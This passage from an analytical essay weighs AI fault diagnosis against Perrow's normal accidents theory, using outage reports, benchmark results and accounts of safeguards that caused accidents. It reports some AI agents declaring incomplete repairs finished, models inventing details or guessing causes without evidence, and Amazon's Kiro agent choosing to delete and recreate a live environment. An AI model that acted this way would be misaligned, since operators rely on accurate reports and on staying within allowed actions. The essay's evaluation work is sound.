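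The deletions began at 17:56 UTC, and an engineer found and stopped the task at 18:46. Engineers restored the last blocks at 23:03. Tuber and Trumic give the total duration as 6 hours 7 minutes, but their timeline adds up to 5 hours 7 minutes. On that timeline, an instant diagnosis would have removed 50 minutes, or about 16% of the total.

The task withdrew about 1,100 blocks in those 50 minutes. If it worked at a steady rate, stopping it at 18:13, when engineers first became involved, would have spared about 700 of them, even though the outage might have been only 33 minutes shorter.

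Recovery was slow because the blocks were in different states. Engineers or customers could restore about 800 of them by announcing them again. The other 300 or so had also lost their settings, so engineers had to send a new configuration to every machine in the network. Cloudflare was building a system to return quickly to an earlier working state, but had not finished it.

| Outage | Start until cause found | Cause found until main service restored | Remaining clean-up | Share removed by instant diagnosis, if later steps take as long |
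|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 2 h 9 min | 53 min | 2 h 36 min | 38% |
| AWS, October 2025 | 50 min | 2 h 2 min | 11 h 40 min | 6% |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | 50 min | 1 h 44 min | 2 h 33 min | 16% |

For the February outage, the table treats the main service as restored at 20:30, when engineers had finished restoring the blocks that still had their settings.

The companies' remedies mostly concern the other terms. AWS plans to limit how much capacity a failed health check can remove and how much work can enter a crowded queue. Tuber and Trumic propose an automatic stop for changes that happen too fast or too broadly. Later in 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work that would have avoided its 2025 outages, including safer configuration changes and new emergency procedures. These measures add slack and designed-in ways to recover, so they loosen the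 coupling and would help whatever the next fault is. The choice of remedies doesn't prove that faster diagnosis is worth less, because a company can promise to install a limit but can't promise that its engineers will diagnose the next fault correctly.

### What the companies' own reports cannot show

Published reports probably make diagnosis look less useful than it is, because they tend to leave out the cases in which a correct diagnosis was enough. AWS, for example, commits to a public summary only when an event has a broad and significant effect on customers. If engineers diagnose a fault in five minutes and fix it in another five, customers may hardly notice, and nobody outside the company reads about it.

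The timelines also give a single moment when the company knew the cause. An engineer may have suspected it much earlier and failed to convince anyone, as happened with other facts at Three Mile Island. Time that seems to have been spent on diagnosis may have been spent deciding whom to believe, in which case a better diagnostician would save less time than the timelines suggest.

Some technical facts are missing too. The Pragmatic Engineer (2025), a newsletter about software engineering, points out that AWS never explained exactly why the Enactor slowed down, so outsiders don't know how the accident started or whether there was any warning. Cloudflare's figures also don't explain how its file exceeded the limit of 200 entries. The company says the file normally held about 60 entries and doubled in size, which would make only about 120. Elsewhere it says the entries "more than" doubled, but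 they would have had to more than triple.

Perrow complained that accident investigations are rarely disinterested, and in these outages the companies investigated themselves. Both admitted embarrassing faults in their own software, so the reports aren't just excuses. But a company has little reason to publish its engineers' disagreements or the theories they abandoned. The court knew about the bump in the engine room because the Coast Guard held hearings after the *Dauntless Colocotronis* fire. The nearest equivalent in the three outage reports is a screenshot of Cloudflare's internal chat, in which staff worried that they were under attack.

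## How well AI systems diagnose failures

Controlled tests can show how often an AI finds the cause of a failure, because the testers either caused the failure or already know what did. Published timelines of outages cannot show this. Most controlled tests use software, because engineers can break a copy of a web service hundreds of times without hurting anyone, and the service keeps detailed records of its activity.

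### Finding the cause in recorded data

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects 335 failures from a telecom database, a bank and an online marketplace. The AI receives the system's telemetry, which includes event logs, traces that follow a request from one component to the next, and measurements such as processor use. Given a half-hour window, it must identify which component failed first, when, why, or some combination of the three. It scores only if every requested item is right. In January 2025 the best result was 11.34%, from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in a setup that let it write and run its own analysis code.

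Scores have risen since. The *OpenRCA* page on LLM Stats, a website that collects test results, lists 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) cites results for another team's system, RCAFlow, which used the model DeepSeek-V3. It solved 40.4% of the bank's cases, 34.5% of the marketplace's and 47.1% of the telecom database's, or about 39% overall. Without its written troubleshooting knowledge, RCAFlow solved about 12%, roughly the same as Claude 3.5. *DataTrace*, from November 2026, still gives strong models scores well under 50%.

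Gopal and Krishnan tested what such knowledge adds. The marketplace data comes from two deployments with the same layout and the same kinds of fault but different individual components. AI agents studied diagnoses from the first deployment alongside the correct answers and wrote rules for telling the faults apart. On the second deployment, these rules raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 14.1% to 35.9% with identical evidence. Rules that a model wrote from just the names of the faults and measurements raised it only to 19.2%. Prescribing a five-step method of reasoning did not help, and scores were somewhat higher without it, though that difference may be due to chance.

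So GPT-5.2 lacked, among other things, knowledge of how particular faults look in this kind of system, and earlier failures were the best source of that knowledge. A new kind of accident has no earlier failures to learn from, so gains from such knowledge may carry over least to the accidents Perrow had in mind.

IBM's *ITBench* (2025) began with similarly low scores. Agents, meaning AI systems that use tools and take many steps on their own, resolved 11.4% of its reliability scenarios. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) grades diagnosis alone, so its scores aren't comparable with that figure. It contains 59 incidents on Kubernetes, software for running applications across a group of machines. The faults include exhausted resource quotas, failed software updates and broken network connections. The AI searches a saved snapshot of the system and lists the components it identifies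 as responsible. A list that misses any true cause scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of listed components that are correct, so naming both true causes and one wrong component earns 67%.

When ITBench-AA launched in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 with 46%. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page listed GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. Longer investigations didn't guarantee better answers. In the May results, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 steps per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps and scored 46%. Models that investigated for longer tended to add symptoms to their lists of causes, or to name the tool that the testers had used to cause the failure, which is true in a way but counts as an error.

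Averages like these can mislead anyone choosing a diagnostician for a particular system. Hu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, chose between diagnostic methods by their results on other systems. This picked the worse method on up to 5 of 11 subsystems, losing nearly 25 percentage points in the worst case.

An AI can give a correct answer without understanding the failure. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) tested eleven models on 754 replayed incidents covering 57 types of fault. The best accuracy was 78% on one application and 68% on another. But in about three cases in ten, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence needed to confirm it. A model that knows which faults are common can often guess well, but operators need the evidence to decide whether to believe its answer.

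Models also tend to invent details when they have little evidence. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) attributes most of the models' errors on written incident reports to fabricated details and faulty reasoning. In one case, a configuration change to a load balancer had stopped users from uploading files, but the model blamed a generic problem with a service or database. An automatic scoring method still rated the answer highly because the answer described the symptom in the right words.

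### Repairing live systems

In other tests the AI can act. The best-known early one is AIOpsLab, from Microsoft Research. According to *RIVA* (2026), the testers deploy a working application made of many small services and inject a fault, which the AI must detect, locate, diagnose and fix.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 34 problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench and 56 new ones, with at most 30 minutes per run. A language model graded the diagnoses with a nine-question checklist and agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 samples. As of May 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had the highest diagnosis score, with 72.6% correct. This fell to 62.6% when the testers added brief, harmless disturbances elsewhere in the system, and every other agent got worse too.

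The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause. In several runs they found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it had nothing to do with the disturbance they were investigating. The crew at Three Mile Island similarly dismissed readings that didn't fit their belief that a valve was closed.

New kinds of problems seem to have lowered the agents' accuracy more than the disturbances did. The three agents with the stronger models diagnosed the 34 older problems correctly 71% to 77% of the time, but only 26% to 38% of the time on 13 problems of kinds missing from the earlier tests. The sample is small and the figures are unstable. On these 13 problems, Claude Code oddly did better with the disturbances, getting both the diagnosis and the repair right in 49% of runs, compared with 28% without them.

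Some of the 13 were metastable failures, in which a system stays broken after the trigger has gone. In one, the testers gave a hotel-booking service a time limit of a twentieth of a second for internal requests and allowed 30 retries, then loaded it heavily and briefly slowed the processors. Requests timed out together, the retries overloaded the service, and the overload caused more timeouts. A similar congestive collapse prolonged the AWS outage of October 2025. No agent identified both interacting components in any of the metastable problems. In one run, GPT-5.4 found the resource shortage but dismissed the application fault as a consequence of it.

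In another new problem, a disk intermittently failed to read data. The agents settled on the wrong context, as people do. They blamed the application's error handling, and none of them proposed checking the disk, although they could have run that check.

A correct diagnosis helped agents repair failures but was neither necessary nor sufficient. Agents fixed the failure in 68% to 89% of runs after a correct diagnosis and in 22% to 62% after a wrong one. Some repairs worked because the agent recognized a symptom and applied a standard remedy, and others because it kept trying until the system recovered.

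*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) is a later, harder test of newer models. It gave agents an hour to repair a live application while traffic continued, in each of 20 tasks. An attempt passed only if service recovered, the repair survived a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and the agent left everything else intact. The test didn't grade the diagnosis. In October 2026 the best result was about 64%, from GPT-6 Astra. Averaged over each model's settings, Astra passed 59% of attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%.

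Agents reached their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, so slow diagnosis was rarely the obstacle. Incomplete understanding was a bigger one. On the twelve tasks with several planted faults, agents made only part of the necessary repair in 595 of 1,779 attempts. They declared 549 of those attempts finished, but only 15 of the 595 passed. Pass rates were 31% on tasks with more than one cause and 48% on tasks with a single cause, although Fu and colleagues warn against reading this difference as causal because the tasks differed in other ways. More reasoning time made little difference.

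| Test | Task | Best score | Model and date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | Name the component, time or reason | About 39% | DeepSeek-V3 with troubleshooting rules, 2026 | Gopal and Krishnan |
| ITBench-AA | Name every cause and little else | 56.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol, November 2026 | Artificial Analysis |
| Cloud-OpsBench | Find the cause in a replayed incident | 78% on the easier application | Best of eleven models, March 2026 | Lyu |
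| SREGym | Diagnose a live failure | 72.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, May 2026 | Clark and colleagues |
| Incident-Arena | Repair a live failure so that it lasts | About 64% | GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 | Fu and colleagues |

These scores give little evidence about superhuman diagnosis without human scores for comparison. An experienced engineer might score 30% or 90% on ITBench-AA. Fu and colleagues cite one direct comparison, from a July 2026 test of database failures called DBA-Bench. Human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the cases, and the best automated system 17.9%. However, these figures measure repair rather than diagnosis, and the test predates GPT-6 Astra.

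Companies already sell AI that investigates live incidents. In October 2026, the monitoring software company Datadog advertised its Scout 1.0 model as "Frontier Performance at a Fraction of the Cost". This is Datadog's own claim, and the company was comparing Scout with other models, not with on-call engineers. Clark and colleagues report that Datadog and the makers of a rival product, Devin Oncall, used SREGym in their releases.

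Accuracy figures from live use could mislead, because engineers decide the true cause afterwards, sometimes after seeing the AI's answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing on incidents that engineers have already resolved. In *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis*, Bhave (2024) tested an early agent this way at a large IT company and found that adding the discussions attached to incident reports did not significantly improve its performance.

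### Simulated chemical and nuclear plants

Chemical engineers often test fault diagnosis on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant with 41 measurements and a standard set of numbered faults. *LaplaceDiag* (November 2026) describes a model that learns how each control normally affects the plant and looks for changes. It is not a language model. The paper tests it on two faults. In the first, a feed line loses pressure and the control system compensates by adjusting a valve, the sort of masking SINTEF described. In the second, a cooling valve is faulty. The model identified the affected control in 248 of 249 evaluations of the first fault and in all 249 of the second.

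These are excellent results on known faults, but the 249 evaluations come from 83 recordings and three versions of the model, so they are not independent. Each estimate also used 19.2 hours of readings, whereas at Three Mile Island the first fuel rods seem to have ruptured after about two hours.

Researchers have also tested language models on the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026), the prompt lists all six possible answers (normal operation and five single faults), so a random guess would be right one time in six. *OperAItor* (2026) uses a more realistic procedure on another simulated chemical process. The language model receives alarms, trends, pump states and the estimated time before the plant reaches its limits. It ranks possible faults, gives the evidence for and against each, and suggests checks that would tell them apart, but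 it can name only faults from a supplied catalogue. In one configuration, the system also tests its planned responses on an exact copy of the plant's true state, which no real operator has.

Two nuclear projects are further from testing diagnosis. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), GPT-4o uses live readings from an experimental rig to answer questions about it, such as whether it is safe to raise the power. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) tests models on the exam for American reactor operators. The operators at Three Mile Island were licensed and still missed the open valve, so a pass would not show that a model could have found it.

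### Why high scores would not settle the dispute

Both readings of Perrow are compatible with an AI that diagnoses every fault in these tests. They differ mainly on anticipation, which none of the tests measures.

Many of the tests also limit the possible answers. The prompts in OpenRCA list every possible component and reason, and give the number of causes to find. This leaves out the hardest part of diagnosing a system accident, which is recognizing that something not on the list has happened.

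For OpenRCA, three engineers checked 412 failure records and removed 77 because the telemetry was missing, didn't reveal a cause or contradicted the recorded one. The remaining cases test reasoning from adequate evidence, which suits the cognitive reading. The share removed, nearly a fifth, roughly indicates how often a diagnostician couldn't find the cause from real records, although a better reasoner might have found causes that the engineers missed.

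Gopal and Krishnan tried to separate failures of reasoning from ambiguous data. They gave an AI the correct answer to each case and had it look for a chain of evidence leading to it. If the AI found one, they attributed the original error to faulty reasoning, and otherwise to ambiguous data. They acknowledge that a model given the answer can build a chain that the evidence alone would not single out. Downer makes the same complaint about accident investigators. The method therefore tends to overstate how many failures better reasoning could have prevented.

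Several tests involve more than one fault, and SREGym's metastable problems involve real interaction, but the designers planned the combinations in all of the live tests. It is also hard to know whether a failure resembles anything in a model's training data. Exhausted connection pools and wrong port numbers, for example, appear in many manuals and forum posts. Fu and colleagues injected new faults and blocked access to sites that host code. A model could not look up the answer there, but it may still have seen similar faults in training.

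Low scores don't support the structural reading either. The best published result on OpenRCA has more than tripled since January 2025, and the top score on ITBench-AA rose nine points in six months. The finding that no agent understood the metastable failures comes from tests of models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced.

### A test that could tell the readings apart

A better test could start with a detailed simulator of a plant, or a full copy of a software service. A program would draw several small faults at random, each harmless by itself, and keep the runs that ended in serious damage. It would then repeat each of those runs with one fault left out at a time. Write D(F) = 1 if the set of faults F leads to damage and 0 if it doesn't. The program keeps F only if

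D(F) = 1, and D(F without f) = 0 for every fault f in F

If four faults together cause damage and any three of them don't, the accident came from their interaction. Before the test, engineers who know the system would list every dangerous combination they could think of, and the program would discard any run that used one. The remaining runs would fit Perrow's definition closely. The testers wouldn't know the combinations either, because only the program would have a record of them. SREGym's retry storm would fail the condition that nobody anticipated the combination, since its designers built it on purpose.

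The AI and a human crew would then see only the readings that real operators have, and some of those readings would be wrong. Some runs should contain no fault, and in others the readings should fit two causes equally well, so that the right answer is to say so. "None of the known faults" would also have to be an acceptable answer.

Each run also needs a deadline for the diagnosis. Testers could find it by replaying the run and making the correct response later each time, until it no longer prevented the damage. A diagnosis after that point would score zero, however accurate.

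The test would compare three arrangements: a human crew alone, a crew with an AI that diagnoses faults as they happen, and a system that an AI has searched for possible failures beforehand, with engineers fixing what it found. The second could do well on either reading. The third would show whether further searching keeps making surprises rarer, as the cognitive reading predicts, or whether their rate levels off.

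About 90 runs of each arrangement would usually be enough to detect a fall in the rate of damage from 50% to 30%, so a test can show that an AI makes system accidents rarer. It cannot show that none remain, because the true rate could still be as high as 1% per run after 300 runs without one.

More seriously, a simulator contains only the connections its makers knew about. A simulated *Dauntless Colocotronis* would have let oil into the engine room only if someone had already thought of that route. A second stage would therefore have to use real systems. An AI could run alongside the engineers at many sites and record timestamped diagnoses before anyone knew the cause. Nobody would have designed those failures, so nobody could have leaked the answers or put them on a list. Most would be component failures, and collecting enough system accidents could take years. Fifty plants with ten shutdowns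 a year each would supply 500 cases annually, but only five system accidents if those made up one case in a hundred.

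## Whether an AI diagnostician adds new ways to fail

An AI that watches a plant for faults would be one more safety device, and Perrow distrusted added safety devices. Each one can fail and has to connect to the equipment it protects, so it can contribute to the accidents it is meant to prevent. An AI diagnostician is worth having only if it prevents more accidents than it causes, which high accuracy alone doesn't guarantee.

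### How safeguards cause accidents

According to *Normal Accidents* (p. 73), Hagen traced common-mode failures to added complexity and complained that every fix proposed so far had meant "more components and more complexity in system design".

In other examples in the book, a safeguard started the failure. On one of the Ranger probes that NASA sent to the moon, a short in a testing circuit, itself a safety device, drained the power supplies before the probe arrived. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer concluded that the more backups a system has, the more chances there are for one to switch on when it shouldn't. The message that carried NORAD's false missile warning was sent only to confirm that the channel was working.

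*Accidents, Normal* attributes one of the four failures at Three Mile Island to "a newly installed safety device", the misleading indicator light. Without the light, the operators would have known less, but they would also have had less reason to feel sure that the valve was shut. An AI's diagnosis could do harm in the same way, by making operators confident in a wrong conclusion.

Sagan noticed that system accidents are often associated with backups and safety devices, and he argued in 1996 that redundancy may do more harm than good. High reliability researchers disagree, and count backups among the reasons their organizations are safe. Both can be right, because each extra device brings a smaller benefit than the last while its own risk stays the same. Suppose a plant needs a safeguard d times a year, each of its n devices fails to respond with probability q, and each device causes an accident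 by itself c times a year. Then, roughly,

accidents per year = d × q^n + n × c

The table assumes that the plant needs a safeguard once in ten years, that each device fails one time in ten, and that each causes an accident once in 2,000 years.

| Devices | Accidents the devices fail to stop, per 10,000 years | Accidents the devices cause, per 10,000 years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
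| 1 | 100 | 5 | 105 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 20 | 20.1 |

The first two devices are very valuable, and the fourth makes the plant slightly more dangerous. The figures are invented, and the devices are assumed to fail independently. If a shared fault disabled all of them one time in a hundred, it would add about ten accidents per 10,000 years to each of the last three rows, and more devices of the same kind wouldn't prevent any of them.

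Plants already have many safeguards, so an AI diagnostician would come late in this sequence. It would be added to catch the accidents that get past all the others, and if it did, it would be worth more than an ordinary fourth device.

### From reading the sensors to acting on them

Even an AI that only reads the sensors could create a common-mode connection. If the AI and the control room displays take their data from the same network, one fault in that network can make both wrong. Staff who check the AI's diagnosis against the displays will then find that the two agree.

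The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when software also acts on a bad reading. Boeing had added a function that pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be pointing too steeply upwards, and the function relied on one sensor at a time. In two crashes that killed 346 people, in 2018 and 2019, the sensor was wrong and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down.

One model might also serve many plants, and all of them would share its mistakes. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, makes this point about weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Thousands of identical machines can all make exactly the same mistake, which is very unlikely among people because they err in different ways.

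Suppose the crews at 100 plants would each independently misdiagnose a rare fault 10% of the time. If the fault occurred at every plant, about ten crews would get it wrong, and the chance of more than 20 doing so is below one in a thousand. Now suppose all 100 plants use the same AI model, which has a 2% chance of a blind spot for that fault. The average number of misdiagnoses would fall to two, but there would be a 2% chance of a misdiagnosis at all 100 plants.

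This matters less for power plants than for armies, because the same rare fault seldom strikes many plants at once. The first accident would expose the blind spot, and the developer could then correct the model everywhere, much as the whole industry learned from Aloha. Updates are more worrying because a faulty version could reach every plant on the same day, as Cloudflare's oversized file reached every machine in its network.

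Shared blind spots also weaken second opinions. A fresh copy of the model would not carry over the first copy's earlier guesses, but it would have the same blind spots. Perrow saw an advantage in people's minds being limited in different ways, because a colleague who thinks in numbers and one who thinks in pictures will frame the same problem differently. Using several copies of one model would lose much of that advantage.

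Operators may lose their skill as well. If a crew used to diagnose 20 faults a year and an AI now handles 99 out of every 100, the crew will diagnose one fault every five years, and it will probably be a hard one. Something like this happened on Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly the aircraft by hand with unreliable readings. They stalled it and did not recover. Perrow describes operators at chemical plants who overrode the central automatic system, cut off parts of the plant and shut them down by hand. Crews that rarely intervene may lose the ability to do this.

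The human check can fail even when the staff are competent. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery misidentified a British Tornado aircraft as an incoming missile. The system that should have recognized friendly aircraft was known to work badly. The Patriot needed a person's approval to fire, and the operator accepted its identification and approved the launch. Both of the Tornado's crew died. An Army investigation later criticized a culture of "trusting the system without question".

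Scharre counts the misidentification, the friend-or-foe system and the operator as three independent failures, but the operator was relying on the machine's identification, so the operator's failure was not independent of the misidentification. A human check adds protection only when the person has other evidence and enough time to use it. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had both when a warning system reported five American missiles. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five, and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm.

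In a fast accident, the crew may not have time to check the AI's diagnosis. For example, if the AI diagnoses a fault in one minute but the crew needs fifteen to confirm it, and the damage becomes irreversible after ten, the crew has to trust the diagnosis or lose the plant. In slower accidents, people can often test a diagnosis by acting on it, as the crew at Three Mile Island could have done by closing the block valve.

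An AI's advice can also conflict with someone else's. In 2002 two aircraft were converging over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Onboard collision warning systems instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend. The air traffic controller, who didn't know this, told the first crew to descend. They followed his instruction, the other crew followed their warning system, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. Either the controller's instruction or the warning systems' instructions would probably have kept the aircraft apart if given alone.

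### Why some researchers expect AI to have normal accidents

Maas (2018) argues in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* that AI systems meet all of Perrow's criteria, and that many AI applications may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power is. Their inner workings are opaque, and they often run too fast for people to intervene. Monitoring software and automatic shut-offs add parts that can themselves fail unnoticed. Opacity also makes it harder to learn from close calls, because operators may not recognize one.

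Maas allows two exceptions. The risk is smaller when nothing irreversible can happen until people act on the AI's output, and they have time to spot errors. It may also be smaller when everyone wants the system to be safe, as in healthcare or transport, because they are more willing to share lessons. He considers competitive settings, such as war, the worst cases. A diagnostician that only advises the staff of a power plant fits both exceptions, at least in a slow accident. Maas also suggests that future AI systems might make more reliable monitors by recognizing "signatures of failure", but he ends by remarking that historically "the error always gets through".

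Scharre reaches a similar view of autonomous weapons, and his second Patriot case is closer to a system accident than the first. After the Tornado was lost, the Army kept Patriot batteries on standby so that they could not fire automatically. On 2 April one battery reported an incoming missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched from standby to ready to prepare for it. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired at once, and its missile hit an American F/A-18 fighter and killed the pilot. The standby rule was a safeguard, but it created a step that the operator did not know would fire the weapon.

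More recent work extends the argument beyond single machines. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) finds that AI systems increasingly show feedback loops, cascading effects and a risk of rare, extreme outcomes. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares AI developers with the organizations behind Three Mile Island, *Challenger* and the 737 MAX. It argues that an organization can complete every safety process and still cause a disaster, however capable its AI is. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a model's accuracy, stresses that many accidents happen while every component works as intended. An accurate diagnostician could therefore still contribute to an accident, as the collision warning system did over Überlingen.

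Separate automated systems can also interact in ways that nobody planned. Scharre gives the example of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. In their first report, American regulators blamed an automated program that sold shares unusually fast and set off a reaction among high-speed trading programs. Other researchers dispute that account, but they agree with the regulators that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

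The resemblance to Perrow's systems makes accidents of this kind plausible in a plant with an AI diagnostician, but we can't infer from it how often they would happen. That depends a lot on how much the AI can do. An AI that can only display a ranked list of possible faults can surprise people in far fewer ways than a group of agents that can run code.

### Amazon's disputed incidents

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that an AI tool had caused an interruption at AWS the previous December. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* (2026), which summarizes the story, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper's sources said the tool had the same permissions as the engineers, who did not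 need a second person's approval.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected one spending-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. Amazon argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same thing.

Both accounts could be accurate, since an AI tool can take a drastic step that only a badly set permission allows. Amazon's argument shows that such an accident could happen without AI, but it doesn't rule out that AI makes such accidents more frequent. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its public replies give no error rates. Perrow would probably have distrusted the verdict of user error, and Amazon's own remedy included a change to the system, which was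 to require peer review for changes to live systems.

The December interruption was probably not a system accident. One employee told the newspaper that AI agents had caused at least two "small but entirely foreseeable" outages. Amazon denies that the second affected AWS. If the employee is right, the interruption came from the familiar danger of giving a powerful tool too much access.

In March 2026, Amazon described another incident, this time in its online shop. It is a better test of a diagnostician that can only advise. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the resulting mistake spread further than it should have. An AI adviser can therefore add a path to an accident even when it has no control over the equipment.

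### Why the added risk might be small

An AI that only advises still adds much less coupling than one that acts. Its advice passes through a person, who takes time and can refuse. Engineers can install a one-way data link so that a fault in the AI cannot reach the controls. Aviation has long used a safety system that works only by sharing information. Perrow describes the Air Safety Reporting System, set up in 1975, which received over 4,000 reports a year of incidents and near accidents. In 1974 a TWA flight had crashed into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a confusing map and the reports from air traffic control. United Airlines had already warned its pilots of the hazard through a similar programme, but TWA had none. Perrow thought that nuclear power and shipping would benefit greatly from such a system.

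An AI could also look for dangerous interactions in the design before the plant runs, when a mistake may only waste an engineer's time. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes an Amazon technique that pairs AI with automated reasoning, which uses logic to check what a program can do. Amazon claims the technique finds "one-in-a-million bugs" in open-source software that the most advanced AI models miss. If it works as described, it could catch timing errors like the one that brought down DynamoDB in October 2025. However, software is easier to check than pipework because the code is a complete description of the program.

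An AI used in design could also address Hagen's complaint that engineers only ever added components, by looking for safeguards to remove, such as the fourth device in the table. It would need good estimates of how often each device causes trouble, and plants may not have recorded this.

Civil aviation is the best evidence that added safety systems can help overall. Airliners now have far more warning systems and automatic controls than they did in the 1960s, and they crash far less often. The collision warning system contributed to the disaster over Überlingen, but airlines kept it, and authorities made clear that crews should follow it even when a controller disagrees. Midair collisions between airliners have remained extremely rare. Better air traffic control, radar and engines also made flying safer, so we can't tell from the record how much each device contributed. Still, the record is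 evidence against the view that adding safeguards to a complex, tightly coupled system must make it more dangerous.

Aviation achieved this slowly, by correcting each system after it failed. Downer points out that learning about reactors from hundreds of accidents would be unacceptable. An AI diagnostician in a nuclear plant would therefore have to learn mostly from minor events and simulations.

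### What would show a net gain

Write A for the rate of serious accidents without the AI, s for the share that it prevents, and b for the rate of new ones that it causes. The AI reduces accidents if

s × A > b

The rarer accidents already are, the harder it is for an AI to reduce them overall. Suppose a plant has one serious accident in 1,000 years and the AI prevents half of them. It then prevents one every 2,000 years, so it must cause fewer than one in that time to make the plant safer. If it takes 100 actions a year on its own, fewer than one in 200,000 may lead to a serious accident. If it instead makes 100 suggestions a year and the staff catch nine out of ten dangerous ones, fewer than one suggestion in 20,000 may be dangerous. The limits would be looser if the AI also prevented component failure accidents, which are much more common.

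Counting serious accidents would take too long. To be 95% confident that the AI causes fewer than one per 2,000 reactor-years, its owners would need about 6,000 reactor-years of operation without one. The world has roughly 400 power reactors, so this would take about 15 years even if all of them used the AI, and the developer would replace the model many times in that period.

Studying smaller events would give an answer sooner. Plants could adopt the AI in random order, so that those still waiting serve as a comparison. Investigators would record the failures the AI helped to contain and every case in which it raised a false alarm, distracted the crew or gave advice that made things worse. They could not estimate b from reports of successes alone.

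Operators need to know how often an AI diagnostician gives dangerous advice both per reading and per emergency, because an AI that almost never does so could look excellent by the first measure and poor by the second. Similarly, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, a rate of 18%, which Army investigators called unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the rate per flight was tiny.

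Some effects would appear only if someone tested for them. Crews should sometimes handle simulated faults with the AI switched off, to check that their results don't get worse from year to year. In other simulations, testers should have the AI give a wrong diagnosis to see whether the crew notices. Testers could also feed the AI and the control room the same false reading, or give several models the same fault to see whether they make the same mistake.

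Owners might also respond to a superhuman diagnostician by running their plants hotter or with fewer staff. Perrow observes that as ski equipment and slopes became safer, resorts attracted more novices, who had more accidents and ran into experienced skiers. *Accidents, Normal* says that American power companies scaled up the navy's small reactor design to an unsafe size to save money. Investigators should therefore compare plants at the same output and staffing, and also report what happens to total accidents when owners can change both.
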